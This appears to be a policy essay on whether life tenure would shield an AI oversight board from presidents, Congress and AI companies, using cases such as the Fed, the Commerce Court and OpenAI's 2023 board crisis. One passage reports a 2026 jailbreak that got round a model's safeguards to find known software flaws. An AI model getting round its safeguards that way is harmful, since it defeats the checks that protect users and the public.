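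There is a decent argument for the change, because the NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than CAISI does and published test results can help attackers. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside it and, as far as possible, keep publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI still wasn't publishing in November. Life tenure for its director would not have prevented any of this, because the order took away the work without changing the director's post.

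### Money and staff

From the 1970s Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports for legislators on subjects such as missile defence and genetic engineering. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for savings stopped funding the office, which closed that September. It had around 140 staff and cost about $22 million a year. Critics thought its reports came too slowly to be useful, while supporters suspected that its doubts about missile defence had made it enemies. Congress never repealed the law that created the office.

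That case closely resembles an AI testing body under Congress, the arrangement that would fit best with the Supreme Court's rulings on removal. Even if nobody could have dismissed its members, they would have kept their titles but had no staff and nothing to test.

Congress can put mild financial pressure even on judges, because the ban on cutting their pay does not stop it from withholding a raise. In 1964, after rulings on school prayer and electoral districts had angered many legislators, Congress gave Supreme Court justices a raise of only $4,500 and other federal judges $7,500. Nobody has shown that the smaller raise changed a ruling.

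An administration also shows through its budget which office it wants to use. The Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls and issued the order against Anthropic's models in June 2026. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau was asking that summer for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million. The increase alone is about eighteen times CAISI's annual funding. Companies sometimes want their examiner to be stronger. ABC News noted that OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money.

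### Empty seats

Most boards cannot act without a minimum number of members, called a quorum. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights, has five seats with six-year terms. In January 2025 the White House dismissed two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, both of whom Trump had nominated in his first term, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The chair was already about to leave, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that these departures left one Republican, who could not open or close projects. Staff could only continue work the board had already approved.

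The effects reached beyond Washington. LeBlanc told Just Security that the agreement under which companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States relied substantially on the board's independent reports.

LeBlanc and Felten sued and won in the trial court, but the government appealed. The two men argued that without them the board could not perform the duties Congress had given it. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025) answered that the Supreme Court had heard much the same argument about other boards and had let those dismissals take effect anyway. Courts have not treated the loss of a quorum as a reason to reinstate a dismissed member.

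Dismissal caused most of the damage there, and life tenure would have prevented that part. The Merit Systems Protection Board is a purer example because nobody was dismissed. It has three seats and needs two members to decide a case. One member left in January 2017, the President and the Senate did not fill the empty seats, and the board had no quorum until March 2022. About 3,800 cases piled up.

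A larger board is harder to disable in this way. Suppose an AI oversight board has seven members and needs four for a quorum. If members serve staggered fourteen-year terms and must leave when their terms end, a President who refuses to fill any seat will break the quorum at the fourth vacancy, which takes up to eight years. Life tenure usually slows this further because fewer members leave, which counts in its favour as long as the board isn't small and the members aren't all old.

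### What Presidents did to the Federal Reserve

To measure pressure on the Federal Reserve, Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, went through the Presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016. He found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts between Presidents and Fed officials. The contacts lasted 53 minutes on average, and 92 per cent were with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

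Contact isn't necessarily pressure, since a President may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore built the study around late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Nixon met the Federal Reserve chair, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of that year. White House tapes record Nixon asking an adviser how far his influence on Burns had gone, and Burns complained in his diary about the President's demands. The votes also suggest pressure. Between Burns's appointment and the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the bank's rate-setting committee were for tighter policy than Burns got through. After the election, 12 of 17 dissents were for easier policy.

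The statistical part is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each quarter's interest rates, prices, output and contacts from their past values. Whatever the equations fail to predict is a shock. Drechsel identified a shock as political pressure if contacts and prices rose while interest rates fell, and required that such a shock be the main cause of the jump in contacts in late 1971.

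A shock that adds ten contacts in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point at first and leaves prices about 4 per cent higher after several years. It doesn't raise output or reduce unemployment. Drechsel also estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7 per cent over a decade. This is consistent with the first estimate, because half of Nixon's 34 meetings is 17, and 17 contacts at 4 per cent for every ten gives a little under 7 per cent.

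The method assumes that prices rise at first, so the direction of the effect is partly built in, while the data determine its size and how long it lasts. The result also depends heavily on the view that Burns gave in, which most but not all historians of the period hold. Drechsel got similar estimates after adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure in the 1960s, so the finding depends less on one President.

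The law protected Burns from dismissal as a governor, but he was an old friend of Nixon's, had worked for him in the White House and owed him the job. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would independently "conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed".

Counting private meetings would miss much of the more recent pressure. Drechsel found only nine contacts with Trump in the calendars of the bank's chairs for Trump's first term, when Trump was criticising the bank in public. In 2025 Trump repeatedly demanded lower rates, and the White House attacked the cost of renovating the bank's headquarters. In September the Senate confirmed Stephen Miran, who chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, as a governor. Miran took unpaid leave from the White House job instead of resigning, and at his first meeting cast the only vote for a larger rate cut.

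In January 2026 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell announced that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas over his Senate testimony about the renovation of its buildings. Powell described the inquiry as a pretext for punishing the Fed's decisions on interest rates. Later that month its rate-setting committee left rates unchanged, so the subpoenas did not get the President a quick cut. Nobody can observe their effect on officials who might one day want to disagree with the White House. The subpoenas and the attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook over a mortgage form make serving as a governor a greater personal burden.

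Life tenure does not stop investigations either. In 1969 *Life* magazine revealed that Justice Abe Fortas of the Supreme Court had accepted $20,000 from the foundation of a financier under federal investigation. Nixon's attorney general then took further documents privately to the Chief Justice, and Fortas resigned within days. The conduct was serious and Fortas arguably had to resign, but his resignation was also convenient for Nixon, who had inherited a liberal Court and got another seat to fill.

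### Ignoring the findings, and the order against Fable 5

Unlike a court order, which binds the officials it names, a report binds nobody unless a statute gives it some effect. In January 2020 the Comptroller General's office concluded that the White House budget office had broken the law by holding back military aid to Ukraine. The budget office said it disagreed, and the finding had no further legal effect, despite the Comptroller General's job security.

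The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raised the opposite problem. The government acted on a safety finding that no independent body had weighed in public, and the company disputed it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived on 12 June without details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The company says it reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too.

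An unnamed senior administration official gave a different account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's response to problems with the release. The warning reportedly came from researchers at Amazon. The Center for AI Safety also fairly pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, the same model without the strict safeguards, too dangerous for general release, so a way around the safeguards would matter a great deal if it worked broadly. The two sides disagreed about how broadly it worked, and a testing board could settle that kind of dispute.

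Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to. He said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses models. But CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing only days before the order, so outsiders could not check whether its tests supported the decision.

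The standoff ended on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5, then relaxed the controls on both models. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future models before release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not submit models voluntarily.

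If CAISI's director had held office for life, the Commerce Secretary could still have sent the letter, because the power to send it came from export law, not CAISI. A director with life tenure and a legal right to publish might have told the public what the tests found. For the board to do more than inform the public, a statute would have to stop other departments from restricting a model on safety grounds, or clearing one, until the board had reported. A President would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and would then decide what counted as one.

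### Who fills the seats

Choosing the members is the President's most powerful way to influence the board, because a member who already agrees with the President doesn't need to be threatened or pressured. Appointments are also hard to challenge in court, and their effects last as long as the members serve.

Lumiere's fourteen-year terms would let a two-term President fill four of the seven seats. With n seats and terms of T years, a seat opens every T/n years, so a President makes an average of 8n/T appointments in eight years. That is half the board when T is 16, whatever the number of seats, so longer terms reduce the President's share but more seats do not. Because seats open one at a time, a board of seven would need terms of almost nineteen years to ensure that a two-term President never fills more than three. Two consecutive Presidents of the same party, like Ronald Reagan and George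 H. W. Bush between 1981 and 1993, would fill six of the seven seats under Lumiere's terms.

The calculation also assumes that members serve their full terms. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve under the same design, so a President should get two appointments in four years. But Trump appointed four new governors in his first term and Joe Biden appointed four in the next, because governors leave early and each early departure gives the sitting President an extra appointment.

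Under life tenure, seats open by chance instead of on a schedule. The law professors Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren found that Supreme Court justices who left between 1971 and 2006 had served about 26 years on average. On a board of seven with the same average, a seat would open about every 3.7 years. If vacancies came at random, a President would have roughly a one in three chance of filling no seats in four years. The chance of at least four vacancies in eight years would be about one in six, whereas Lumiere's design guarantees four. On this measure, life tenure limits a later President better than staggered fourteen-year terms do, but the number of seats each President fills depends on luck. Jimmy Carter appointed no Supreme Court justices in four years, and Trump appointed three in his first four.

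Members can choose when to retire, so vacancies aren't random. Anthony Kennedy left the Supreme Court in 2018, when a Republican President and Senate could replace him, and Stephen Breyer left in 2022, when Democrats controlled both. Ruth Bader Ginsburg did not retire while Barack Obama was President, and her death in September 2020 gave Donald Trump his third appointment. Justices may have had other reasons for their timing, including age and health. But if members usually wait for a President they like, each seat tends to stay with the side that first won it, and the majority changes mainly when a member dies while the other side holds the presidency.

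This makes the first appointments very important, because the President who signs the law creating the board fills all seven seats at once. If the first terms were staggered to last two, four, six and so on up to fourteen years, and that President left office before the first seat opened, the President's appointees would lose their majority after eight years. With life tenure, seven members appointed at about fifty could easily keep a majority for twenty years or more, and could then retire under a President of their choice.

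The Senate would have to confirm the nominees to a federal board, but a simple majority is enough, and the President's party often has one. A rule that no more than four members may come from one party, as in Lumiere's plan, would help a little. A President could still nominate members of the other party who shared the administration's views on AI, because views on AI don't follow party lines closely.

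If one President appointed the whole board for life, the other party would also have a strong reason to get rid of it. Adams appointed sixteen judges in 1801, and Congress abolished their courts little more than a year later.

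## Pressure from AI companies on a public board

An AI company cannot dismiss a member of a federal board, so a rule against dismissal does little directly to protect members from the company. Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, argued more broadly in the Texas Law Review (2010) that lawyers define an independent agency by its leaders' protection from the President, even though Congress often creates such agencies because it fears the industries they regulate. Barkow describes four ways an industry influences an agency. Companies can afford to follow everything the agency does and challenge it in court, they give money to the politicians who oversee it, they later hire its officials, and they hold information it needs.

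Life tenure helps most against job offers from companies. It helps a little against lawsuits, because officials whose posts are safe can keep going through a long case, though the case still uses up the board's staff and money. It does not reduce the board's reliance on companies for information.

### The next job

A member who serves a seven-year term will probably need another job afterward, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models the member has been testing. Life tenure would remove the need to find another employer.

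The US patent office provides some of the best evidence that officials think about later employers when they decide cases. Many of its examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patent applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

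This could have an innocent explanation. An examiner might admire a firm's work, approve more of it and later join the firm for the same reason. Several further tests make that less likely:

- The office hands out applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners could not simply pick the easy ones from a favoured firm.
- Examiners who left were also more generous to firms they might have joined. They granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer.
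- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions.
- Later inventors cited the favoured patents 21 to 27 per cent less often, which suggests that the examiners had lowered their standards.

In another test, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at where examiners had studied. People often go back to work near their old university, and examiners chose theirs long before they decided any patents. Examiners who later left the office granted more patents to firms near their old university, but those who stayed did not.

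That difference is encouraging for life tenure, because it suggests that people who mean to stay don't court outside employers. But the examiners who stayed had chosen to, and a post for life would not make everyone want to stay. The examiners were also career civil servants, whom the government could not easily dismiss, and that security did not stop those who planned to leave from favoring their next employer.

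Life tenure doesn't stop an official from leaving for a company. In 2006 J. Michael Luttig gave up a seat on a federal appeals court to become general counsel of Boeing. To entirely remove board members' motive to favor a future employer, a statute would have to ban them from working for AI companies after they leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such bans can deter talented people from joining. Life tenure makes a ban easier to justify, because members who can keep their salary for life give up less than members who must find another job when their term ends.

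Other research suggests that the revolving door does not always reward leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and that law firms defending companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) hire its harsher former prosecutors. Companies may want a strict official who knows how a strict agency works. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that firms appointed 10.3 to 28.9 per cent more former regulators after the rules on those firms became markedly stricter. A tough AI oversight board might therefore make its members more employable, and some of them would not need to be lenient to get a job offer.

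The patent study also concerns junior staff, who had wide discretion because their supervisors mostly approved their decisions with little checking. Members of an AI oversight board would rely on dozens of engineers to run tests and judge the results. If only the members had life tenure, the engineers would still be thinking about their next job.

### Who would accept a post for life

Job offers from industry make life tenure attractive as a safeguard, but they also make the posts hard to fill. Nguyen and colleagues call talent the scarcest resource for testing advanced models, since the expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while one with a law degree can earn as much as $160,000 to start at a law firm. The gap would be far larger for an AI engineer. A federal trial judge earns about $250,000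 a year, a quarter of what Thomas estimates a good AI engineer costs.

Judges accept lower pay partly because a judge who reaches 65 after fifteen years on the bench can retire on full salary for life. That might attract someone appointed at 55, but an engineer of 35 would have to wait thirty years for it, in a field where few people can predict their work five years ahead. A post for life is therefore likely to appeal most to academics, people near the end of their careers, and former employees of AI companies who have already made their money.

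Former employees of AI companies often still hold shares. Federal law generally bars executive-branch officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, so a new member would have to sell the shares or stay out of decisions about that company. Selling is harder when the company is not listed on a stock exchange, and standing aside weakens a small board. For example, a seven-member board that needs four members to act could not decide anything about a company's models if four members still held shares from working there. With life tenure, the problem could last for decades unless the members sell.

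Nguyen and colleagues would rather build a profession of evaluators. They suggest paying for people's studies in return for years of public service, as the intelligence agencies do. They also suggest stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, to stop evaluation from being a "waystation" to a job at an AI company. This would help protect the staff as well as the board from company pressure. But it would take years to produce senior people, so the board would have to find its first members elsewhere.

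### What a company lets the board see

Judges usually hear from two sides, and each side has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. A court can also order a party to hand over documents and can punish a refusal. An AI oversight board would normally deal with one company at a time, and that company would know far more than the board about its own model.

Outside testers still need the companies' permission and sign non-disclosure agreements, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an independent body without guaranteed access is "free to evaluate only what it is allowed to see". A company might show the board its finished model and withhold the versions it uses internally, or summarize an incident without sharing the logs. A member with life tenure could complain without fear of dismissal, but the company could still refuse to submit its next model, or sue over a published finding if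 the member had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

Companies already have some reason to cooperate. But the early access that Anthropic promised the government in June 2026 depends on the threat of another export order from the Commerce Department. If the department lost interest in issuing one, the board's members would keep their posts but have nothing to review.

Nguyen and colleagues want AI companies to commit to several years of both funding and access in one agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would cover internal systems that the public never uses. It would also have to continue after release, because AI systems change and a test result applies only to the version tested.

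A statute could go further and order companies to open their models and records. That would put the board's tenure at risk, because *Slaughter* left the status of compulsory inspection unclear. The board might have to choose between members who are hard to fire and a legal right to see what it is testing. For a board whose main job is measurement, access probably matters more, because a secure member who sees only what a company has selected can be honest and still give a dangerous model a good report.

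### Who pays for the tests

Many of the 2026 proposals would have the industry pay for testing. Credit ratings are a worrying precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds, and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators, and say it undermined public trust during the crisis.

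Some current plans come close to copying it. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court. Under these schemes the company typically chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who fails a model may lose the client, and protections in the auditor's employment contract would not prevent that.

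If there is a single public board, and a statute sets a fee that every large AI company must pay, no company can punish a bad report by going elsewhere. Lumiere's draft would fund its commission this way. So would ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which cites the fees that drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a proven model.

The law that lets the FDA collect its main drug fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates targets with the industry for how quickly it will review new drugs. Faster reviews may be good for patients, but the negotiations give the industry a regular say in how its regulator works. An AI oversight board funded this way would have to negotiate its budget every few years with the companies it tests, and its members could give way to protect that budget even if their own salaries were guaranteed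 for life.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but that the people who define what counts as "safe" receive no industry money. They also point out that FINRA has a formal majority of public members, yet observers still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities. Life tenure would slow changes in who sits on the board, but a member's investments, friendships and family connections can change a lot over twenty-five years.

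AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. That gives insurers a better incentive than auditors have. But insurers normally price a risk from past losses, and there are none from an AI catastrophe.

### The economics course for judges

Companies can also influence officials by teaching them, and federal judges offer unusually good evidence of this because they already had life tenure. In 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne started an intensive two-week economics course for federal judges. Business corporations and conservative foundations provided much of the money. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Lecturers included the free-market advocate Milton Friedman and the more liberal economist Paul Samuelson. Judges appointed by both parties attended, and Ruth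 Bader Ginsburg praised the teaching. By the early 1990s almost half of all sitting federal judges had taken the course.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured what happened to the judges' decisions afterwards. Judges who never attended differ from those who did, so the main analysis uses only judges who attended at some point, and compares those who had just been with those who went earlier or later. The course was oversubscribed for years and admitted people in order of application, which made the exact year partly a matter of luck. In simplified form, the model is:

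vote = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × (1 after the course, 0 before)

The number γ is the effect of the course. Appeal court judges became about 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies, and they used more economic language in their opinions. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted person to prison. The increase was smaller and statistically insignificant for drug crimes, and Friedman, one of the lecturers, wanted to legalise drugs. So the changes roughly followed what the judges had been taught.

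The study can measure the course's effect only in the first years after a judge attended, because the judges in the comparison group eventually attended too. In some analyses of votes against agencies, the judges' votes were already changing in the three years before they went. Ash and colleagues show that this earlier change disappears under other reasonable assumptions, but they cannot rule out that some judges were becoming more conservative anyway and chose the course for that reason. Estimates of the effect on economic cases, based on a smaller set of cases coded by hand as liberal or conservative, range from 5 to 30 points. Even with the lowest figure, Ash and colleagues calculate that the course could explain a tenth of the rightward shift in federal judges' votes between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

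The course influenced these judges without threats or bribes. It taught mainstream economics, which Ash and colleagues suspect is why it worked, since judges would have seen through obvious propaganda. The organisers influenced the judges mainly by choosing the subjects and who taught them. One regular lecturer recalled that the liberal economists were given topics on which they could do little harm.

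An AI oversight board would be at least as open to this kind of influence. Its members would need constant teaching, and many of the best teachers would work for the companies. A company researcher could give an accurate and useful lecture on testing that also left members thinking certain risks were remote and certain delays pointless. Cutting members off from industry would be a poor answer, because some of what they learn from it will be right. Ash and colleagues mention a related study in which public utility regulators set prices closer to those implied by standard financial theory after a finance course. It would be safer for members to hear from several companies and their critics, and for the board to publish who paid for what.

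### Election money

Companies can also pressure a board through the politicians who appoint its members, set its budget and could impeach them. Barkow cites Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001 and described how members of Congress kept threatening its budget if it regulated aggressively. One of those threats came when the SEC tried to make auditors more independent of their clients.

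AI companies and their investors entered American elections on a large scale in 2026 through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The money came from two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

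These groups spent heavily when Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

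The spending led to few clear victories in the general election. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had mocked her as "Data Center Darline". Stan reports that most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

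Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's general election money went mostly to safe seats. It could hardly change who won, but it may earn the goodwill of politicians who will be in Congress for a long time. Those politicians will vote on an AI board's budget and powers, and the senators among them will vote on its members. Just over a third of the Senate is also enough to save a board member from removal.

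Life tenure makes a sympathetic board member more valuable to a company. If such a member is worth the same amount to the company every year, a seat that lasts 26 years, the recent average for a Supreme Court justice, is worth 3.7 times as much as one that lasts seven. If the company discounts future years at 10 per cent a year, the longer seat is worth almost twice as much. Life tenure would therefore protect members from a company's political allies after Senate confirmation, but give the company more reason to spend money beforehand to influence who is appointed.

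The committees also threaten state boards, which are the main legal way to combine strong tenure with real power. According to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, donors linked to OpenAI and Andreessen's firm are spending to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A federal law that overrode state rules could leave a state board's members secure in their jobs but with no work to do.

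The split between the networks offers some protection against capture, which is easiest when all the organised pressure comes from one side. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI's president often funded opposing sides. But the two could agree on a particular question, such as how much a test should cost them.

### The Commerce Court

The Commerce Court is the nearest historical test of life-tenured specialists overseeing one powerful industry. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways. The Federal Judicial Center's *Commerce Court, 1910-1913* explains that a movement then grew for a specialised court to hear appeals against the commission's orders. Congress created the court in June 1910, though many members objected, and it opened in February 1911.

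The Commerce Court had five judges, who served staggered terms of up to five years. President William Howard Taft also appointed them to regional appeal courts at the same time, so they had posts for life and would return to ordinary cases when those terms ended. The Chief Justice would then fill the vacancies with judges from other courts. On paper this was a careful design, because the judges did not need jobs from the railways and no President could replace them with the railways' friends or enemies.

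Within months, members of Congress and private critics were calling for the court to be abolished. It had reversed many of the commission's orders, and the Supreme Court then overturned many of its decisions. *Commerce, Court of* says that it appeared "unduly solicitous for railroad interests". Karst (1986), in *Commerce Court*, adds that Democrats in Congress saw it as a threat to railway regulation. The court's reversals of the commission don't prove bias, because the railways brought most of the challenges and even an impartial court would have helped them whenever it corrected a legal error. But the Supreme Court's disagreement with the court makes the complaint of bias more plausible.

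Then it emerged that one of the judges, Robert Archbald, had sought profitable coal deals from companies tied to railways with business before the court. In July 1912 the House impeached him on thirteen charges, which included asking litigants and lawyers for gifts, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Commerce Court Judge Is Impeached, Convicted*. The Senate found him guilty on five of them on 13 January 1913 and removed him. Archbald's post was as secure as any in the country, but he wanted more money than it paid. Life tenure can free an official from needing a company's favours without stopping the official from asking for them.

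Congress voted to abolish the court within a month of Archbald's impeachment, but Taft vetoed the bill, one of two such vetoes Karst counts in 1912. Taft's successor, Woodrow Wilson, supported a third bill in October 1913, and the court closed on the last day of that year, less than three years after it opened. The final law let the four remaining judges stay on the federal bench, although a majority of the House and a large minority of the Senate had opposed this.

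Life tenure protected the judges but not their court. Congress could not dismiss them for their rulings or change the court by waiting for new appointments, so it abolished the court. Congress could also abolish an AI oversight board that seemed too friendly to the companies, even if most of its members were honest. It could do the same to a board that seemed too strict, if the companies had more friends in Congress.

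The Commerce Court isn't a perfect test, because no judge was supposed to stay on it for more than a few years, and five people over three years make a very small sample. The court's critics wanted to protect the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose members could be dismissed only for cause, from judges who favoured the railways. But in Senate testimony many years later, the law professor Nicholas Bagley listed the commission among the prime examples of captured agencies, because it had consistently protected the industries it regulated. Neither life tenure nor protection from dismissal without cause kept the railways' influence out for good.

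### Can better design limit capture?

Barkow accepts that protection from removal can help, because an industry may press the President to restrain an agency. But this protection does little if the industry works through Congress or another agency instead. Barkow proposes five other features, which the law had largely neglected. The table applies each of them to an AI oversight board.

| Feature | What it could mean for an AI oversight board |
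|---|---|
| Source of funding | Fees that companies must pay and Congress does not vote on each year |
| Qualifications and later jobs | Technical expertise as a condition of appointment, and a ban on working for AI companies afterwards |
| Relations with other federal agencies | Shared authority, so that a company cannot escape by winning over one agency |
| Relations with the states | Power for state officials to enforce the rules if federal officials will not |
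| Political tools | A right to publish findings, and a formal role for public advocates |

Barkow tested the argument on two agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had the traditional protection against dismissal, and a review on the law site Jotwell calls the commission notoriously ineffective. The new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had several of the additional features. For example, it could draw its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress for it every year.

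The first example is weaker evidence of capture than it appears. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Regulation of Consumer Product Safety* (2026) presents the same commission as an excellent illustration of why independent agencies should exist. Government auditors found that the commission lacked good data and had too few resources. A weak agency may be underfunded without being captured, although an industry may be the reason it is underfunded.

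In *Designing Agency Independence* (2011), the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger welcomed the financial bureau and the other reforms of that period as an unusual chance to test theories of agency design in practice. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the President could dismiss the bureau's director at will. President Trump did so in February 2025, and a new acting director told the staff to stop nearly all their work and declined the next payment from the Federal Reserve. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Independent funding did not help under a director who refused to ask for the money. Protection from removal therefore matters more than Barkow's argument might suggest, because the other features depend on someone who wants to use them.

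Tai (2019) objects that shutting out industry influence also shuts out information that a regulator needs. Tai would rather use the influence, for example through penalty defaults, which are rules that treat a company harshly unless it discloses what it knows. Under an AI law, a model might fail automatically until the company handed over its logs. That would solve much of the access problem, but a board that enforced such a rule would be exercising executive power and would lose its protection from the President.

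Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, admires Barkow's proposals but doubts that they help once an industry has captured an agency. Congress has little to gain from repairing the agency, because voters will hardly notice and the industry will fight the repair. Capture is also a matter of degree and hard to prove. Bagley cites the federal agency that inspects pipelines, whose record was poor after a series of fatal accidents. Industry influence might explain that record, but so might a lack of staff, weak legal powers or incompetence. To prove capture, an investigator would have to show that the agency would have acted differently without the industry's pressure.

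The same difficulty would arise if an AI oversight board approved a model that later caused harm. The members might have wanted to please the company, the company might have withheld relevant logs, or the tests might have been the best available at the time.

Bagley proposes a separate body that investigates other agencies for signs of capture, compares their contacts with industry to their decisions, and reports what it finds. Such a body would be useful for an AI oversight board because it could investigate the staff as well as the members and would not need to remove anybody. But Bagley would put it in the executive branch, where a President who wanted the board to favour a particular AI company could pressure the investigators.

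## Boards that AI companies create themselves

The ruling in *Slaughter* covers officials who use the President's power, which the directors of a private company do not use. So an AI company could promise the members of its own oversight board a post for life, and the President could not dismiss them. Pressure would come mainly from the company's managers, investors and staff, and the company would have written the rules on removal.

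### Charters, trusts and contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law normally lets the holders of a majority of the shares remove a director without giving a reason. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove one, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. But staggered terms can last at most three years, so an ordinary company cannot appoint a director for life.

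A trust can give its trustees tenure closer to a judge's. They can serve without an end date, and a court can remove one who seriously breaches the trust. Prakash and Smith described a similar old procedure for offices held during good behaviour, in which a court heard the evidence. If the company gives the trust shares with special voting rights, the trustees can choose the company's directors.

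Safety staff would need a contract that limits the grounds for dismissing them, because American employers may usually dismiss people for any reason that the law doesn't forbid. Courts seldom order a company to rehire someone over a broken contract, so an employee who sues and wins usually gets money instead of the job.

| Where the protection is written | Whom or what it can protect | Who can go to court over it | Who can change it |
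|---|---|---|---|
| Company charter | Directors | Stockholders and directors | Directors and stockholders together |
| Trust agreement | Trustees | Whoever the agreement or state law names | Whoever the agreement names |
| Employment contract | Safety staff | The employee | The employee and the company together |
| Agreement with a state Attorney General | The powers of a safety committee | The Attorney General | The company and the Attorney General together |

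Only the arrangement in the last row lets anyone sue on the public's behalf, unless a trust agreement names an outsider who can. OpenAI is subject to that arrangement because it began as a charity, and state Attorneys General supervise charities. They would not have this power over an AI company that had always been a business.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors once had about as much legal security as a private board can have. The company started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its directors kept control when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so no investor could vote the directors out, and they chose their own successors.

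On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had been "not consistently candid" with them (Caputo 2024, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*) and told the public almost nothing else. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. Over the weekend it and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead named a new interim chief executive late on Sunday. Within hours Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group there. OpenAI's staff then threatened in a letter to follow them unless the directors resigned, and more than 700 of about 770 employees eventually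 signed it. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

The directors agreed late on Tuesday to bring Altman back under a new board. Only one of the four who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

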